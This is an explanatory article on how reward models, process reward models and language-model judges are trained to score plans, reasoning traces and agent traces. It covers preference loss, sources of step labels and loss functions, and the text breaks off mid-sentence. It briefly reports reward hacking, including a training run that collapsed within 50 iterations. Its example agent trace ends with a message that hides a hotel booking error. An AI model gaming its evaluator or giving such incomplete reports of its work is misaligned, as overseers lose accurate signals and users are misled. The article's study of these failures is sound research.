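# Training reward models and evaluators to judge plans, reasoning traces and other multi-step AI outputs

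## What a reward model does with a multi-step output

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the output of another model. It takes a request and a response and returns a number, which should be higher for better responses. Developers of large language models use these numbers to choose among responses and train the models that write them. Many responses are now long and made of linked parts. A response may be a plan, a chain of reasoning that leads to an answer, or a record of the actions of an agent, which is a language model that acts through tools such as search engines and booking sites. Such outputs are harder to score than a short reply.

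The model that receives the scores is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. In *Foundations of Large Language Models*, Xiao and Zhu (2026) describe the text so far as the state, the next token as the action, and the model's probabilities for the next token as the policy. A judge is a language model that reads an output and returns a verdict in words or numbers. Some judges are specially trained, and others are general-purpose models with a suitable prompt. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) reprints a well-known prompt that tells the judge to compare two answers, explain its reasons briefly, ignore the answers' length and order, and end with a fixed code for the winner. The word "evaluator" covers both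 reward models and judges.

Some tasks need no learned evaluator because a program can run tests on code or compare a maths answer with the key. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that many such checkers report only on the end result, and that they depend on a reference answer or an exact specification. A request to organise a weekend away, for example, has no reference answer.

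### A weekend in Lyon

Suppose a traveller in Paris asks an agent for a trip to Lyon from Friday to Sunday, for at most 500 euros, with something to do each day. The agent drafts a plan: trains out on Friday morning and back on Sunday evening (120 euros), a hotel for Friday and Saturday nights (220 euros), and a walking tour, a museum and a boat trip, one per day (120 euros together). The total is 460 euros. The agent then carries out the plan, and its trace, the full record of what it did in order, has eight steps:

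1. Search for trains.
2. Book the trains, out on Friday and back on Sunday.
3. Search for hotels.
4. Book a hotel for two nights, starting on Saturday.
5. Book the walking tour for Friday.
6. Book the museum for Saturday.
7. Book the boat trip for Sunday.
8. Tell the traveller that the trains, a two-night hotel stay and three activities are in place for 460 euros.

The plan is sound, but step 4 doesn't follow it, so the traveller has no room on Friday night and has paid for one on Sunday night, after the train home. The final message contains no false statements, but it doesn't reveal the mistake.

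### Two uses of a score

In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N outputs for the same request, the evaluator scores each one, and the system keeps the output with the highest score. For the Lyon trip, the policy might draft four plans and the traveller would see only the best. Selecting among traces makes more sense in a simulator, since running four of them for real would mean paying for four sets of bookings. A simpler method is to take a majority vote over final answers, but Liu and colleagues note that voting can fail when the policy is more likely to produce wrong answers than right ones, whereas an evaluator can still pick out a rare correct one. Voting also makes little sense for plans, since two good plans seldom match. Xiao and Zhu describe a limit of best-of-N selection, which is that the N outputs often differ in wording but hardly at all in substance, leaving the evaluator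 little to choose from.

Reinforcement learning uses the score to change the policy itself. The policy writes an output, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make outputs with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. This cycle repeats over many batches of requests. In the standard setup that Lambert describes, the algorithm compares the new policy with a frozen copy of the original and subtracts a penalty from the score when the two differ too much.

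In best-of-N selection, an evaluator's mistake leads to a poor choice among N outputs but does not change the policy. In reinforcement learning, the policy can learn to produce whatever the evaluator overrates, so its score rises while the quality of its work stays flat or falls. Researchers call this reward hacking.

### The preference loss

Developers usually train a reward model on comparisons, in which a person or another model marks the better of two responses to the same request. Direct ratings are an alternative, but Xiao and Zhu warn that different experts may rate similar outputs inconsistently, and a model trained to reproduce the exact ratings learns that inconsistency too.

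The standard way to learn from comparisons is the preference loss, also known as the Bradley-Terry loss after a statistical model from 1952. A loss is a number that training tries to make small. For one pair it is

L = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)),

where r is the reward model's score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The expression inside the logarithm is the probability, according to the reward model, that the preferred response wins the comparison.

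An annotator compares the trace above with a corrected version in which step 4 books the hotel from Friday, and prefers the corrected one. If the reward model scores the corrected trace 2.0 and the faulty one 0.5, the difference is 1.5, σ(1.5) is about 0.82, and the loss is −log 0.82, or about 0.20. If the scores are swapped, the difference is −1.5 and the loss is about 1.70. Equal scores give a loss of about 0.69. Training therefore raises the preferred trace's score relative to the other's, most strongly for pairs the model ranks wrongly.

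The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same loss as 2.0 and 0.5, so a score of 2.0 has no fixed meaning. The annotator marks only which trace is better overall, without identifying the hotels or step 4 as the reason, so the reward model has to learn from many such pairs what makes one trace better than another.

Most reward models are language models with a small extra layer that converts the internal representation at a given token into a number. These models process text from left to right, so the representation at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, and only the last token's representation can reflect the whole response. The standard method therefore uses the number at the last token as the score and discards the others, both in training and in use.

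In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) tested the scores at earlier tokens by training standard reward models from seven base models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The reward models picked the preferred response in 84 to 94 percent of test pairs at the last token, but in only 48 to 60 percent at the middle token, where guessing would give 50. A modified version of the largest model, trained with extra loss terms for the earlier tokens, reached 88.9 percent at the middle token, so much of the information needed was already available there. In another test, the response was a list of Fibonacci numbers with a 10 in place of an 8. The standard model's scores along the list were noisy, while the modified model's dropped sharply at the wrong number. A developer therefore can't rely on a standard reward model's score after each step to find the bad hotel booking.

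### Scores for wholes, steps and criteria

An outcome reward model takes the request and the complete output and returns one score for the whole. Lambert uses the term only for models that learn from labels of right and wrong, typically by predicting at every token whether the final answer will be correct. He treats models trained with the preference loss as a separate class. Liu and colleagues apply the term to any model that scores complete responses, including those trained on preferences. The wider sense is more useful for long outputs because all the models it covers learn from judgements on whole outputs, however many steps those contain.

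A process reward model takes the request, the steps so far and the current step, and scores the current step. Training one usually requires labels for individual steps, which come from human annotators or automatic methods. Xiao and Zhu illustrate the benefit of step labels with a school puzzle whose answer is 35. One solution reasons correctly throughout. The other wrongly takes 40 as the largest value allowed, notices that 40 does not fit, subtracts 5 and also arrives at 35. Judging only the final answer would rate the two solutions equally, but step labels distinguish them.

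A rubric splits the judgement by criterion, not by step. It is a list of criteria in ordinary language for a given request, and *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) stresses the advantage that people can inspect each component of the result. The criteria may each get their own verdict, or the judge may weigh them all at once; *Autorubric* (2026), which presents an open-source framework for such evaluations, calls rubrics of the separate kind analytic and those with a single overall score holistic. In the common analytic form that *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) sets out, a judge reads the request, the response and one criterion, and returns 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. The score is then

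s = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_K v_K,

where the v's are the verdicts and the w's are weights that add up to 1. *Autorubric* also allows negative weights, which take points off for faults.

Aggregation is the rule that combines scores or verdicts on parts of an output, such as its steps, into a single score for the whole. Best-of-N selection needs that score to rank outputs. The weighted sum above is one such rule, and common choices for step scores include the minimum, the product and the last value. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) separates the weights, which scale how much each criterion contributes, from the aggregation method, which determines how the scores are mapped and combined, so the same weights can be used with different methods.

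With invented but plausible figures, and evaluators that work as they should, the faulty Lyon trace would produce the following.

| Evaluator | Input | Output for the faulty trace |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward model | Request and whole trace | 0.5 (against 2.0 for the corrected trace) |
| Process reward model | Request, earlier steps and current step, eight times over | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.10, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.90 |
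| Judge without a rubric | Instructions, request and trace | "Fail. The hotel stay begins on Saturday, so there is no room on Friday night." |
| Judge with a rubric | Request, trace and four criteria | Trains on the right days: 1. Room on Friday and Saturday nights: 0. Cost within 500 euros: 1. An activity each day: 1. |

If the trains and the hotel carry weights of 0.3 each and the other two criteria 0.2 each, the rubric score is 0.7. The process reward model's eight scores have a mean of 0.84 and a minimum of 0.10. The corrected trace, with 0.95 at step 4, would have a mean of 0.94 and a minimum of 0.90. How much the night without accommodation lowers the score therefore depends on the aggregation rule, with a drop of 0.10 for the mean and 0.80 for the minimum.

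### Why long, structured outputs are hard to score

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes outcome rewards as easy to produce and scale where a checker exists, but sparse, since they do not identify the step that caused success or failure. In reinforcement learning, a low score for the Lyon trace makes all eight steps less likely, including the seven good ones, and training separates the good steps from the bad one only over many traces. The problem is far worse in a trace of a thousand steps. Scoring each step helps only if a bad step still shows in the combined score. If one step scores 0.10 and the other 999 score 0.95, the low score reduces the mean by less than 0.001.

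Finer scores are not necessarily better. Xiao and Zhu argue that end-of-output scores from people have worked well partly because a choice can often be judged only in the context of the whole output. Liu and colleagues find that process reward models are often better for selecting among outputs of multi-step reasoning when reliable step scores are available. The advantage of these models is less clear in reinforcement learning, because step scores tend to be noisier and the policy can exploit the noise.

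Judges may not check every part of a long trace equally well. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested how well language models judge the steps of tool-using agents. On the longest quarter of traces in each dataset, accuracy on individual steps was 3.8 to 13.5 percentage points lower than overall, and accuracy in finding the first error was 10.8 to 21.7 points lower. Models were especially likely to miss factual errors and broken rules when these were small or buried in long text. One Gemini model stayed fairly accurate when it reasoned before answering, so the weakness may not be permanent. Length can also distort comparisons between traces. *BabelJudge* (2026) defines trajectory-length bias as a preference for the longer trace whether or not the extra steps add anything, and tests for it by padding a good trace with redundant repeats.

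High agreement with human preferences does not rule out such gaps. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges evaluating agents that handle transactions, observes that agreement measures whether a judge ranks outputs as people do, not which errors it misses. The study cites Kamoi and colleagues (2024), who found that GPT-4 and Claude models of the time detected only a small share of real errors in responses, far fewer than people did.

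The judge's input matters at least as much. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated customer-support desk and inserted single faults into correct runs. Four types of fault left the final reply unchanged, much like the hotel booking. A 14-billion-parameter judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34 and 76 percent of these faulty runs, depending on the type. Its input was identical to that from the clean runs, so it flagged those at the same rate and had detected nothing. When told to check each step, the same model caught every fault of the four types and flagged none of 100 clean runs. A scripted desk with one fault per run is an easy test, so the step-by-step result probably overstates the judge's ability. The reply-only judge's failure is more general, because no judge can detect a fault that doesn't change its input.

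The parts of an output also depend on each other. Step 4 is an ordinary hotel booking, and it is wrong only because the trains in step 2 run from Friday to Sunday. A rubric with the looser criterion "a hotel for two nights" would pass the faulty trace on every criterion. The budget depends on all the purchases together, so a hotel that cost 60 euros more could be reasonably priced and still take the trip over 500 euros. Some evaluators score each segment by itself. A process reward model scores each step using the earlier ones, so it has the information to detect the wrong hotel dates, but it cannot use later steps. If the agent buys non-refundable train tickets in step 2 and then finds in step 3 that every hotel is full, the purchase was a mistake, but an evaluator that scored step 2 when it happened would have had no information about the hotels.

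## Where the training labels for steps come from

Step labels for training a process reward model seldom exist in advance, so developers have to produce them. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) groups the sources into human annotation, automated supervision and mixtures of the two, each with a different compromise between accuracy and scale. Depending on the source, a label may mean that a step is correct or that the solution will probably reach the right answer from there, and the model learns to predict whichever of these its labels record.

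### Human annotation

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues made an early comparison of the two kinds of feedback in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They measured final-answer error, which counts wrong answers, and trace error, which counts mistakes in the reasoning even where the answer is right. Feedback on answers alone was enough for a low final-answer error and needed fewer labels, but a low trace error required feedback on the steps or something close to it. They therefore recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of the result exists, and process feedback in most other cases.

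Annotators often mark only the first mistake. *AutoPRM* (2024) describes a procedure in which an annotator reads the question, a standard solution and the model's solution, then looks for the first step with a "significant error". Uesato and colleagues define this as a step whose reasoning is wrong, or one that the solver would have to go back and revise to reach the correct solution. Earlier steps are labeled "correct", and that step and all later ones "incorrect". On the Lyon trace, steps 4 to 8 would all count as incorrect, although booking a museum for Saturday is not a mistake. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) notes that correctness becomes ambiguous after the first error, and some developers leave the later steps out of the training data.

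The best-known set of human labels is PRM800K, which Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues released with *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). Annotators marked each step of solutions to competition maths problems as good, neutral or bad. Lightman and colleagues found that process reward models outperformed outcome reward models, and this result did much to popularise step labels.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared two 72-billion-parameter reward models from Alibaba's Qwen team. In best-of-8 selection, the process reward model was only slightly better, with an average accuracy of 69.3 percent against 68.9 for the outcome reward model. It was much better on ProcessBench, a collection of 3,400 human-labelled maths solutions in which an evaluator must identify the first wrong step or conclude that every step is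 correct. Performance is measured by an F1 score, the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty solutions and accuracy on correct ones, so an evaluator that passes everything scores zero. The process reward model scored 78.3 out of 100 and the outcome reward model 38.9.

Human labels are expensive and contain errors. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) notes that PRM800K's annotators qualified by agreeing with reference labels more than 75 percent of the time, and infers that up to a quarter of the labels may be wrong. That is a worst case, since 75 percent was the minimum and many annotators may have done much better.

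### Rollouts

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) presented a way to label steps without annotators. A developer cuts a solution off after a given step and has a language model, the completer, finish it several times. Each of these continuations is a rollout. The developer compares their final answers with the key and calculates

c = (rollouts that reach the right answer) / (all rollouts).

A soft label is the fraction of rollouts from a step that succeed. A hard label is that fraction converted to 1 or 0. Zhang and colleagues gave a step 1 if at least one of eight rollouts succeeded.

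Take a school problem. A bus has 48 seats and three quarters of them are taken. Nine passengers get off. How many seats are free? The right answer is 21. With invented but plausible rollout counts, a faulty solution might get these labels:

| Step | Rollouts that reach 21 | Soft label | Hard label | Annotator's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Three quarters of 48 is 36, so 36 seats are taken. | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 | Correct |
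| 2. 36 − 9 = 29, so 29 passengers remain. | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 1 | First error |
| 3. 48 − 29 = 19, so 19 seats are free. | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | After the error |

The subtraction in step 2 is wrong, since 36 − 9 is 27. Two of the eight rollouts correct it, so the step gets a hard label of 1 and the first error appears to be in step 3.

If the completer succeeds from a given step with probability p, at least one of eight rollouts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁸. For p = 0.25, that is 0.90, so a mistake that the completer repairs a quarter of the time will usually be labeled correct. The opposite error occurs on hard problems. If a step is correct but the completer succeeds from it only 5 percent of the time, there is a 0.66 probability that all eight rollouts fail and the step is labeled 0.

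*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared rollout labels from four completers with the human labels in ProcessBench and found that some placed the first error too early and others too late. The early labels came mostly from questions that the completer seldom solved from scratch. Late labels were common even on questions that the completer usually solved, and for a strong Qwen model they were concentrated there. Most of the misplaced labels on those questions were only a few steps off.

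A stricter threshold may help with repaired mistakes, but it also marks more of the correct steps in hard problems as wrong. Zhang and colleagues tried thresholds from 1/8 to 7/8 and found that as the threshold rose, the resulting models got worse at choosing among solutions and at finding errors. They recommend the lenient rule.

Rollouts reduce the need for human annotators but use a lot of computing. A ten-step solution with eight rollouts per step needs 80 rollouts. The method also requires a final answer that a program can check, which a plan for a weekend in Lyon doesn't have. Finally, it requires being able to resume from any step, and an agent that books hotels would need a simulator for that.

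The labels are useful despite their errors. *Math-Shepherd* trained a process reward model on them and used it to train Mistral-7B, a language model, with reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose from 77.9 to 84.1 percent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and from 28.6 to 33.0 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems. Using the process reward model to select among outputs raised accuracy further, to 89.1 percent on GSM8K and 43.5 percent on MATH.

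### Correct steps and promising steps

The bus example exposes an ambiguity in the idea of a step score. One possible meaning is that the step is correct given the problem and the steps before it, and nothing that happens later can change that. The other is that the step makes success likely:

v(t) = P(right final answer | problem, steps 1 to t, completer).

This second quantity depends on which model finishes the solution. A better model raises v(t) even if step t stays the same. Zhang and colleagues reserve the name "process reward model" for models that judge correctness and call models that estimate v(t) "value models". Gadetsky and colleagues observe that the literature uses "process reward model" for both.

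Step 2 of the bus solution is incorrect, but the hard label counts it as good because success from there is still possible. Rollouts also sometimes label a correct step as wrong. Suppose the task is to find the last digit of 7²²², which is 9 because the last digits of the powers of 7 repeat in the cycle 7, 9, 3, 1. A solution might begin by rewriting the number as 7 × 7²²¹, which is true but brings the answer no closer. If a weak completer then fails all eight times, the rollouts label this step as wrong.

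Human labels can also mix the two meanings. Uesato and colleagues define a "significant error" as a step that either is wrong or makes the solution unreachable, so an annotator who follows the definition has to think about what comes next.

Which meaning is better depends on the purpose. A system choosing which of several half-finished solutions to continue needs to estimate which is most likely to succeed. Correctness matters more when a person is going to rely on the reasoning or wants to know where it went wrong.

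### Model judges and consensus filtering

A developer can also ask a language model to judge whether each step is correct. These labels are meant to measure correctness, but they are wrong when the model misses a mistake.

Zhang and colleagues labelled the same 860,000 solutions twice, once with rollouts and once with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge, and trained a 7-billion-parameter process reward model on each set of labels. For comparison, they trained one more model on the Math-Shepherd data and another on PRM800K. The table gives all four models' F1 scores on the four parts of ProcessBench, from the easiest problems to the hardest.

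| Source of labels | Training samples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts (Qwen team's data) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Judge (Qwen team's data) | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

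Human labels gave the best average with the least data. Rollouts did best on grade-school problems but fell far behind on olympiad problems. There, the model trained on the Qwen team's rollouts passed only 41.3 percent of the fully correct solutions, compared with 97.1 percent for the model trained on the judge's labels. This fits the finding that rollouts label correct steps as wrong when the problem is too hard for the completer. The comparison of judge and rollouts is well controlled because only the labels differ. The comparison with human labels is less controlled because PRM800K contains different solutions.

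In best-of-8 selection, the order was reversed. The reward model trained on the Qwen team's rollout labels had an average accuracy of 65.9 percent, followed by the models trained on the judge's labels with 65.3 and human labels with 64.9. The differences are small, and a simple majority vote beat all three with 66.2. The two meanings of a label may still explain the order, because best-of-8 selection counts only final answers and rollout labels estimate the chance of a right final answer.

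The difference is most visible in solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. The Omni-MATH subset of ProcessBench has 259 such solutions. The model trained on Math-Shepherd data found the error in 1.2 percent of them, and the one trained on PRM800K found it in 28.2 percent.

Zhang and colleagues then combined the two automatic sources through consensus filtering, which keeps a solution in the training data only if the rollouts and the judge agree on where the first error is. Filtering removed about 60 percent of the 860,000 solutions. The model trained on the remainder did about as well on ProcessBench as the one trained on all of the judge's labels, and much better than the one trained on all of the rollout labels. A larger version started from 3 million samples and kept half. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model averaged 73.5 on ProcessBench, well above PRM800K's 56.5,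 and found 56.0 percent of the errors in those 259 solutions.

Ding and colleagues regard this method as transferring skill from a large judge to a small model. That is probably part of the explanation, but the judge scored only 61.2 on ProcessBench, lower than the model it helped train. Requiring agreement with the rollouts must have removed many of the judge's mistakes.

Ding and colleagues also showed that rollout labels can improve a great deal without a judge. Their method uses the completer's success rate on the whole question, s, to measure how far to trust the completer. They treat solutions with right answers as correct where s is high, and run rollouts only on solutions with wrong answers. Within two steps of the apparent first error, they replace the hard label with min(c/s, 1), where c is the success rate of rollouts from that step. If the completer solves the bus problem every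 time, s is 1 and step 2 gets 0.25 instead of 1. If a completer solves a harder question half the time and succeeds in four of eight rollouts from some step, the label is 0.5/0.5 = 1, because the step has not lowered the completer's chance of success.

With 197,000 samples, this method gave a 7-billion-parameter model an average score of 59.1 on ProcessBench, slightly better than the model trained on PRM800K's human labels. The gain came from the easier problems. On OlympiadBench, the model scored 45.9, while the one trained on human labels scored 50.7. It also accepted only 47.8 percent of correct solutions there, compared with 87.3 percent for the other model. The method therefore makes rollouts less weak on hard problems but doesn't fully fix them.

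Zhang and colleagues' comparison used a judge from 2024. When they used OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from the same year, as a judge on ProcessBench, it scored 87.9. So repeating the comparison with a stronger judge might well show a smaller gap to human labels, or none.

### Alignment to a reference solution

Many mathematics training sets include a full worked solution to each problem, but rollouts use only the final answer. *SPARE*, by Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, gives a language model the problem, the reference solution and the solution to be labelled. For each step, the model identifies the relevant parts of the reference or the problem, explains whether the step agrees with them, and assigns a label. It processes all the steps in one pass.

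SPARE allows a step to match several reference steps, a sentence of the problem or another step of the same solution, because one-to-one matching would leave some correct steps without a match. For example, someone could solve the bus problem by noting that a quarter of the seats, 12, were free at the start, and adding the 9 that became free. Both steps are correct, but a reference solution that counts passengers contains neither of them. About 20 percent of the steps that Rizvi and colleagues labelled by hand needed more than one match.

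On MATH, SPARE used 4,591 tokens per solution and took 15.5 seconds, while rollouts used 10,569 tokens and took 40.5 seconds. SPARE's labels agreed with human labels on 76.2 percent of steps and the rollout labels on 76.4 percent, though the test covered only 56 solutions. Among steps that needed a single match, SPARE marked 30 percent of the incorrect ones as correct, while rollouts marked 33 percent of the correct ones as incorrect. Rizvi and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, much as consensus filtering combines rollouts with a judge.

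The resulting process reward models are lenient. The better one, with 3 billion parameters, passed 89.2 percent of the correct MATH solutions in ProcessBench but located the error in only 16.0 percent of the faulty ones, for an F1 score of 27.1. The model trained on PRM800K scored 62.6, though it was larger and had about six times as much data. A model can do well on correct solutions by rarely flagging errors, and those are the results Rizvi and colleagues stress.

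References can also supply labels in fields without a checkable final answer. *BioPRM* (2026), which covers biology laboratory protocols, used language models to alter published procedures and propose labels for the altered versions. Two people with biological expertise independently reviewed each sample that the team had collected itself, without seeing the proposed labels. Samples from an existing dataset, SciRecipe, got no further manual review. The labels record violations of the reference procedure, and *BioPRM* cautions that the reference doesn't guarantee a successful experiment, so a protocol could pass every step and still fail in the laboratory.

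### Training without step labels

Some methods use no step labels, and one group of these learns from final answers instead. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, PRIME, which trains an outcome reward model on right and wrong answers. The reward model is itself a language model, and its score for a response is a sum of log-likelihood terms, one for each token. The terms for the tokens in a step serve as the reward for that step.

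The method takes little labor or compute, since it needs neither annotators nor rollouts from every step. But it needs answers that a program can check, and the training data doesn't mark which step was wrong. The two public EurusPRM models, which were trained this way, averaged 31.2 and 31.3 on ProcessBench in tests by Zhang and colleagues, close to the result with Math-Shepherd's labels.

Gadetsky and colleagues go further and use no answers either. Their method relies on the probabilities that an ordinary language model assigns to a plus or a minus sign after each step. To test whether step j is the first error, they write a plus after every earlier step and a minus after step j, and calculate

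S(j) = log p⁻(j) + Σ log p⁺(t), summed over the steps t before j,

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the model's probabilities for the two signs. For a solution without errors, every step gets a plus. Suppose the model gives a plus the probabilities 0.9, 0.3 and 0.4 after the three steps of the bus solution. Then S(1) = log 0.1 = −2.30, S(2) = log 0.9 + log 0.7 = −0.46, S(3) = −1.82, and the score for "no error" is −2.23. Step 2 is the most plausible first error.

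The model scores a batch of solutions in one long text, so that the earlier ones serve as examples for the later ones. This made its judgements more reliable, but a batch could score highly just because every solution had the same error position. Gadetsky and colleagues had to add a correction for this. They then used the solutions in PRM800K, without their labels, to train a process reward model to propose error positions with high scores. Training took about 5.5 hours on eight graphics processors, compared with 4.25 hours for a version that used the human labels.

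The trained model scored between 39.8 and 58.3 on the four parts of ProcessBench, 8 to 13 points higher than the same language model judging solutions one at a time. It is still worse at finding errors than the best supervised models. In best-of-8 selection it averaged 60.1 percent, while the version trained on human labels averaged 60.0. All ten process reward models in that comparison scored between 60.0 and 60.8, so the test hardly distinguishes good labels from bad ones.

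More surprisingly, when Gadetsky and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model with reinforcement learning against the version with human labels, training collapsed through reward hacking in fewer than 50 iterations. With the unsupervised version, training finished without visible hacking. When they trained a general-purpose model instead, both versions eventually failed. Gadetsky and colleagues don't yet have a full explanation of the difference.

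"Unsupervised" refers only to the labels. The method draws on what a language model already treats as correct, so the process reward model will also learn the language model's consistent misconceptions.

### Symbolic planners

For some problems, a program can compute the correct label for every step. Pisano and Navigli use planning problems written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal language long used in AI planning competitions. Each problem consists of a set of states, a starting state, a set of goal states, a set of actions, and a rule δ(s, a) that gives the state reached by taking action a in state s. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to a goal state. Pisano and Navigli treat the plan as a chain of reasoning and each action as a step.

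Their algorithm begins in the starting state and repeats the following until it reaches a goal:

1. Pick several actions at random, including some that are impossible in the current state.
2. Give each action a reward, and write it out as a sentence from a template.
3. Use a planner to find the best action, carry it out, and move to the new state.

The planner, Fast Downward, runs with a search method that guarantees the shortest plan. The program checks whether an action is possible, then whether the planner can still reach the goal afterwards, and then whether the best plan from there has to return to an earlier state. These checks sort actions into five levels. Most of the examples below come from a lift at floor 1, where a passenger is waiting to go to floor 3. The dead-end example comes from a puzzle in which an agent must turn off the lights in several rooms, and each door breaks after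 the agent goes through it.

| Level | Reward | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-executable | 0 | The passenger gets out of the lift before getting in. |
| Dead end | 0.25 | The agent leaves a lit room by its only door. |
| Backtracking | 0.5 | The empty lift goes up to floor 2 and will have to come back. |
| Suboptimal | 0.75 | With the passenger inside, the lift stops at floor 2 on the way to floor 3. |
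| Optimal | 1 | The passenger gets in. |

The dead end is the clearest case in which the two meanings give different labels. Walking through an intact door is permitted, so a label for rule-following would be 1, but the move makes success impossible, so a label for the chance of success would be 0. The value of 0.25 is a convention, and it places this move above an impossible one that would change nothing. Unlike rollout labels, though, these rewards don't depend on a completer's ability, because the planner determines exactly whether the goal can still be reached.

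The dataset has 984,974 steps from 14,714 problems in eleven domains, including block stacking, deliveries and the Tower of Hanoi. The shortest plan for each problem averages about eight actions. Generating the data requires only ordinary CPUs. The dataset's main weaknesses are stilted template sentences and a shortage of dead ends, since most of the domains allow recovery from almost any state. Because the algorithm always continues with the best action, none of the steps to be judged come after a mistake.

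Pisano and Navigli added the planning data to existing training sets. On ProcessBench, a Qwen maths model's average score rose from 30.4 to 44.0 when they added it to Math-Shepherd's labels, and from 60.6 to 62.9 when they added it to PRM800K. A Llama model trained on PRM800K went from 46.9 to 49.3. Zhang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, the strongest existing model of this size, rose only from 73.5 to 73.6. The planning data helps most where the original labels are poor. It doesn't replace the maths labels, since a model trained on planning data alone did worse on ProcessBench than one trained on either set of them.

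The combined training sets were twice as large as the originals, and Pisano and Navigli don't report a comparison with sets doubled by adding more mathematics. Some of the gain may therefore come from having more data. This explanation is less convincing outside mathematics, where the gains were larger.

### Transfer from mathematics to other subjects

Nearly all of these labels come from mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Pisano and Navigli tested models trained on such labels in other subjects using MR-Ben, a benchmark in which a model must find the first error in a solution. The model from Zhang and colleagues scored 55.5 in mathematics, but 39.5 in chemistry, 36.4 in physics, 23.5 in medicine, 22.8 in biology and 19.0 in logic. A model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels scored 25.8 in mathematics and averaged 4.6 in the other subjects.

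Planning problems were even harder for some of the models. One version of the PRM800K model passed every correct chain of planning steps but found the first error in only 0.8 percent of the faulty ones, which amounts to approving almost everything. The model from Zhang and colleagues scored 44.0 on the planning test set and 17.3 on the puzzle with the breaking doors.

Adding the planning data to the training set raised the average score outside mathematics from 27.6 to 33.5 for the Qwen model trained on PRM800K, from 4.6 to 18.4 for the one trained on Math-Shepherd's labels, and from 28.2 to 31.8 for the model from Zhang and colleagues. Pisano and Navigli kept the door puzzle out of the training data, and the models trained on the other ten domains scored between 79 and 90 on it. In a sample of 100 cases, they also found that these models were better at catching invalid assumptions and made-up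 constraints in solutions. They suspect that practice in checking whether an action's preconditions hold carries over to ordinary reasoning.

A process reward model needs subject knowledge as well as labels. When both models were trained on PRM800K and the planning data together, the Qwen maths model scored higher than the general-purpose Llama model in mathematics (53.6 to 44.4), but lower in the other subjects (33.5 to 35.7).

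## Loss functions for outputs made of linked parts

The simplest loss functions for training a process reward model average a separate term for each step. Several alternatives link the steps, and some need no step labels because they compare whole traces.

### One term per step

Let p_t be the model's probability that step t is correct, and c_t the label, which is 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one. The usual loss for a trace of T steps is the cross-entropy,

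L = −(1/T) Σ [c_t log p_t + (1 − c_t) log(1 − p_t)],

and a common alternative is the squared error,

L = (1/T) Σ (p_t − c_t)².

Squared error and cross-entropy also both work with soft labels. With unlimited data they would lead to the same model, because each is lowest on average when p_t equals the share of steps like step t that have the label 1. They differ in how heavily they penalise confident mistakes. If the model gives 0.99 to a step with the label 0, the squared error for that step is 0.98, close to its maximum of 1. The cross-entropy is 4.6 and has no maximum.

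Li and Li (2024), in *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, object that cross-entropy loss treats the steps as independent. The model still reads the earlier steps before it scores a new one, but the loss term for step 4 doesn't depend on the score the model gave step 3. The loss also doesn't require a bad step to score well below the good steps around it.

Suppose that only step 4 of the Lyon trace, the hotel booking, has the label 0. One model gives step 4 a score of 0.50 and every other step 0.95. A second model gives step 4 a score of 0.10 and every other step 0.86. The second model separates the bad booking from the other steps much more clearly, but its average cross-entropy is higher (0.15 against 0.13) because its lower scores on the seven good steps add more loss than its lower score on step 4 removes.

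Li and Li give a real example, a solution to the equation x = √(11 − 2x) + 4. The first three steps correctly reach x² − 8x + 16 = 11 − 2x. Step 4 subtracts 11 from both sides but leaves 2x on the right instead of −2x. A process reward model they trained with cross-entropy gave the first three steps 0.92, 0.88 and 0.85, and the faulty step 0.63. Its scores then fell gradually to 0.40 by the last step. If steps scoring below 0.5 were marked wrong, the first error would appear to be in step 6.

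### The position of the first error

The rest of that solution shows why labels after the first error are doubtful. Step 5 correctly rearranges the faulty equation into x² − 10x + 5 = 0. Step 6 factors this as (x − 5)(x − 1) = 0, which is wrong for this equation but right for the one that step 4 should have led to. (The final answer, 5 and 1, is still wrong, because 1 doesn't satisfy the original equation.) An annotator could defend either label for step 5, a valid inference from a false premise, and for step 6, an invalid inference that happens to cancel the earlier error.

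Gadetsky and colleagues avoid the question by training the model to predict where the first error is. The probability that it is in step j is

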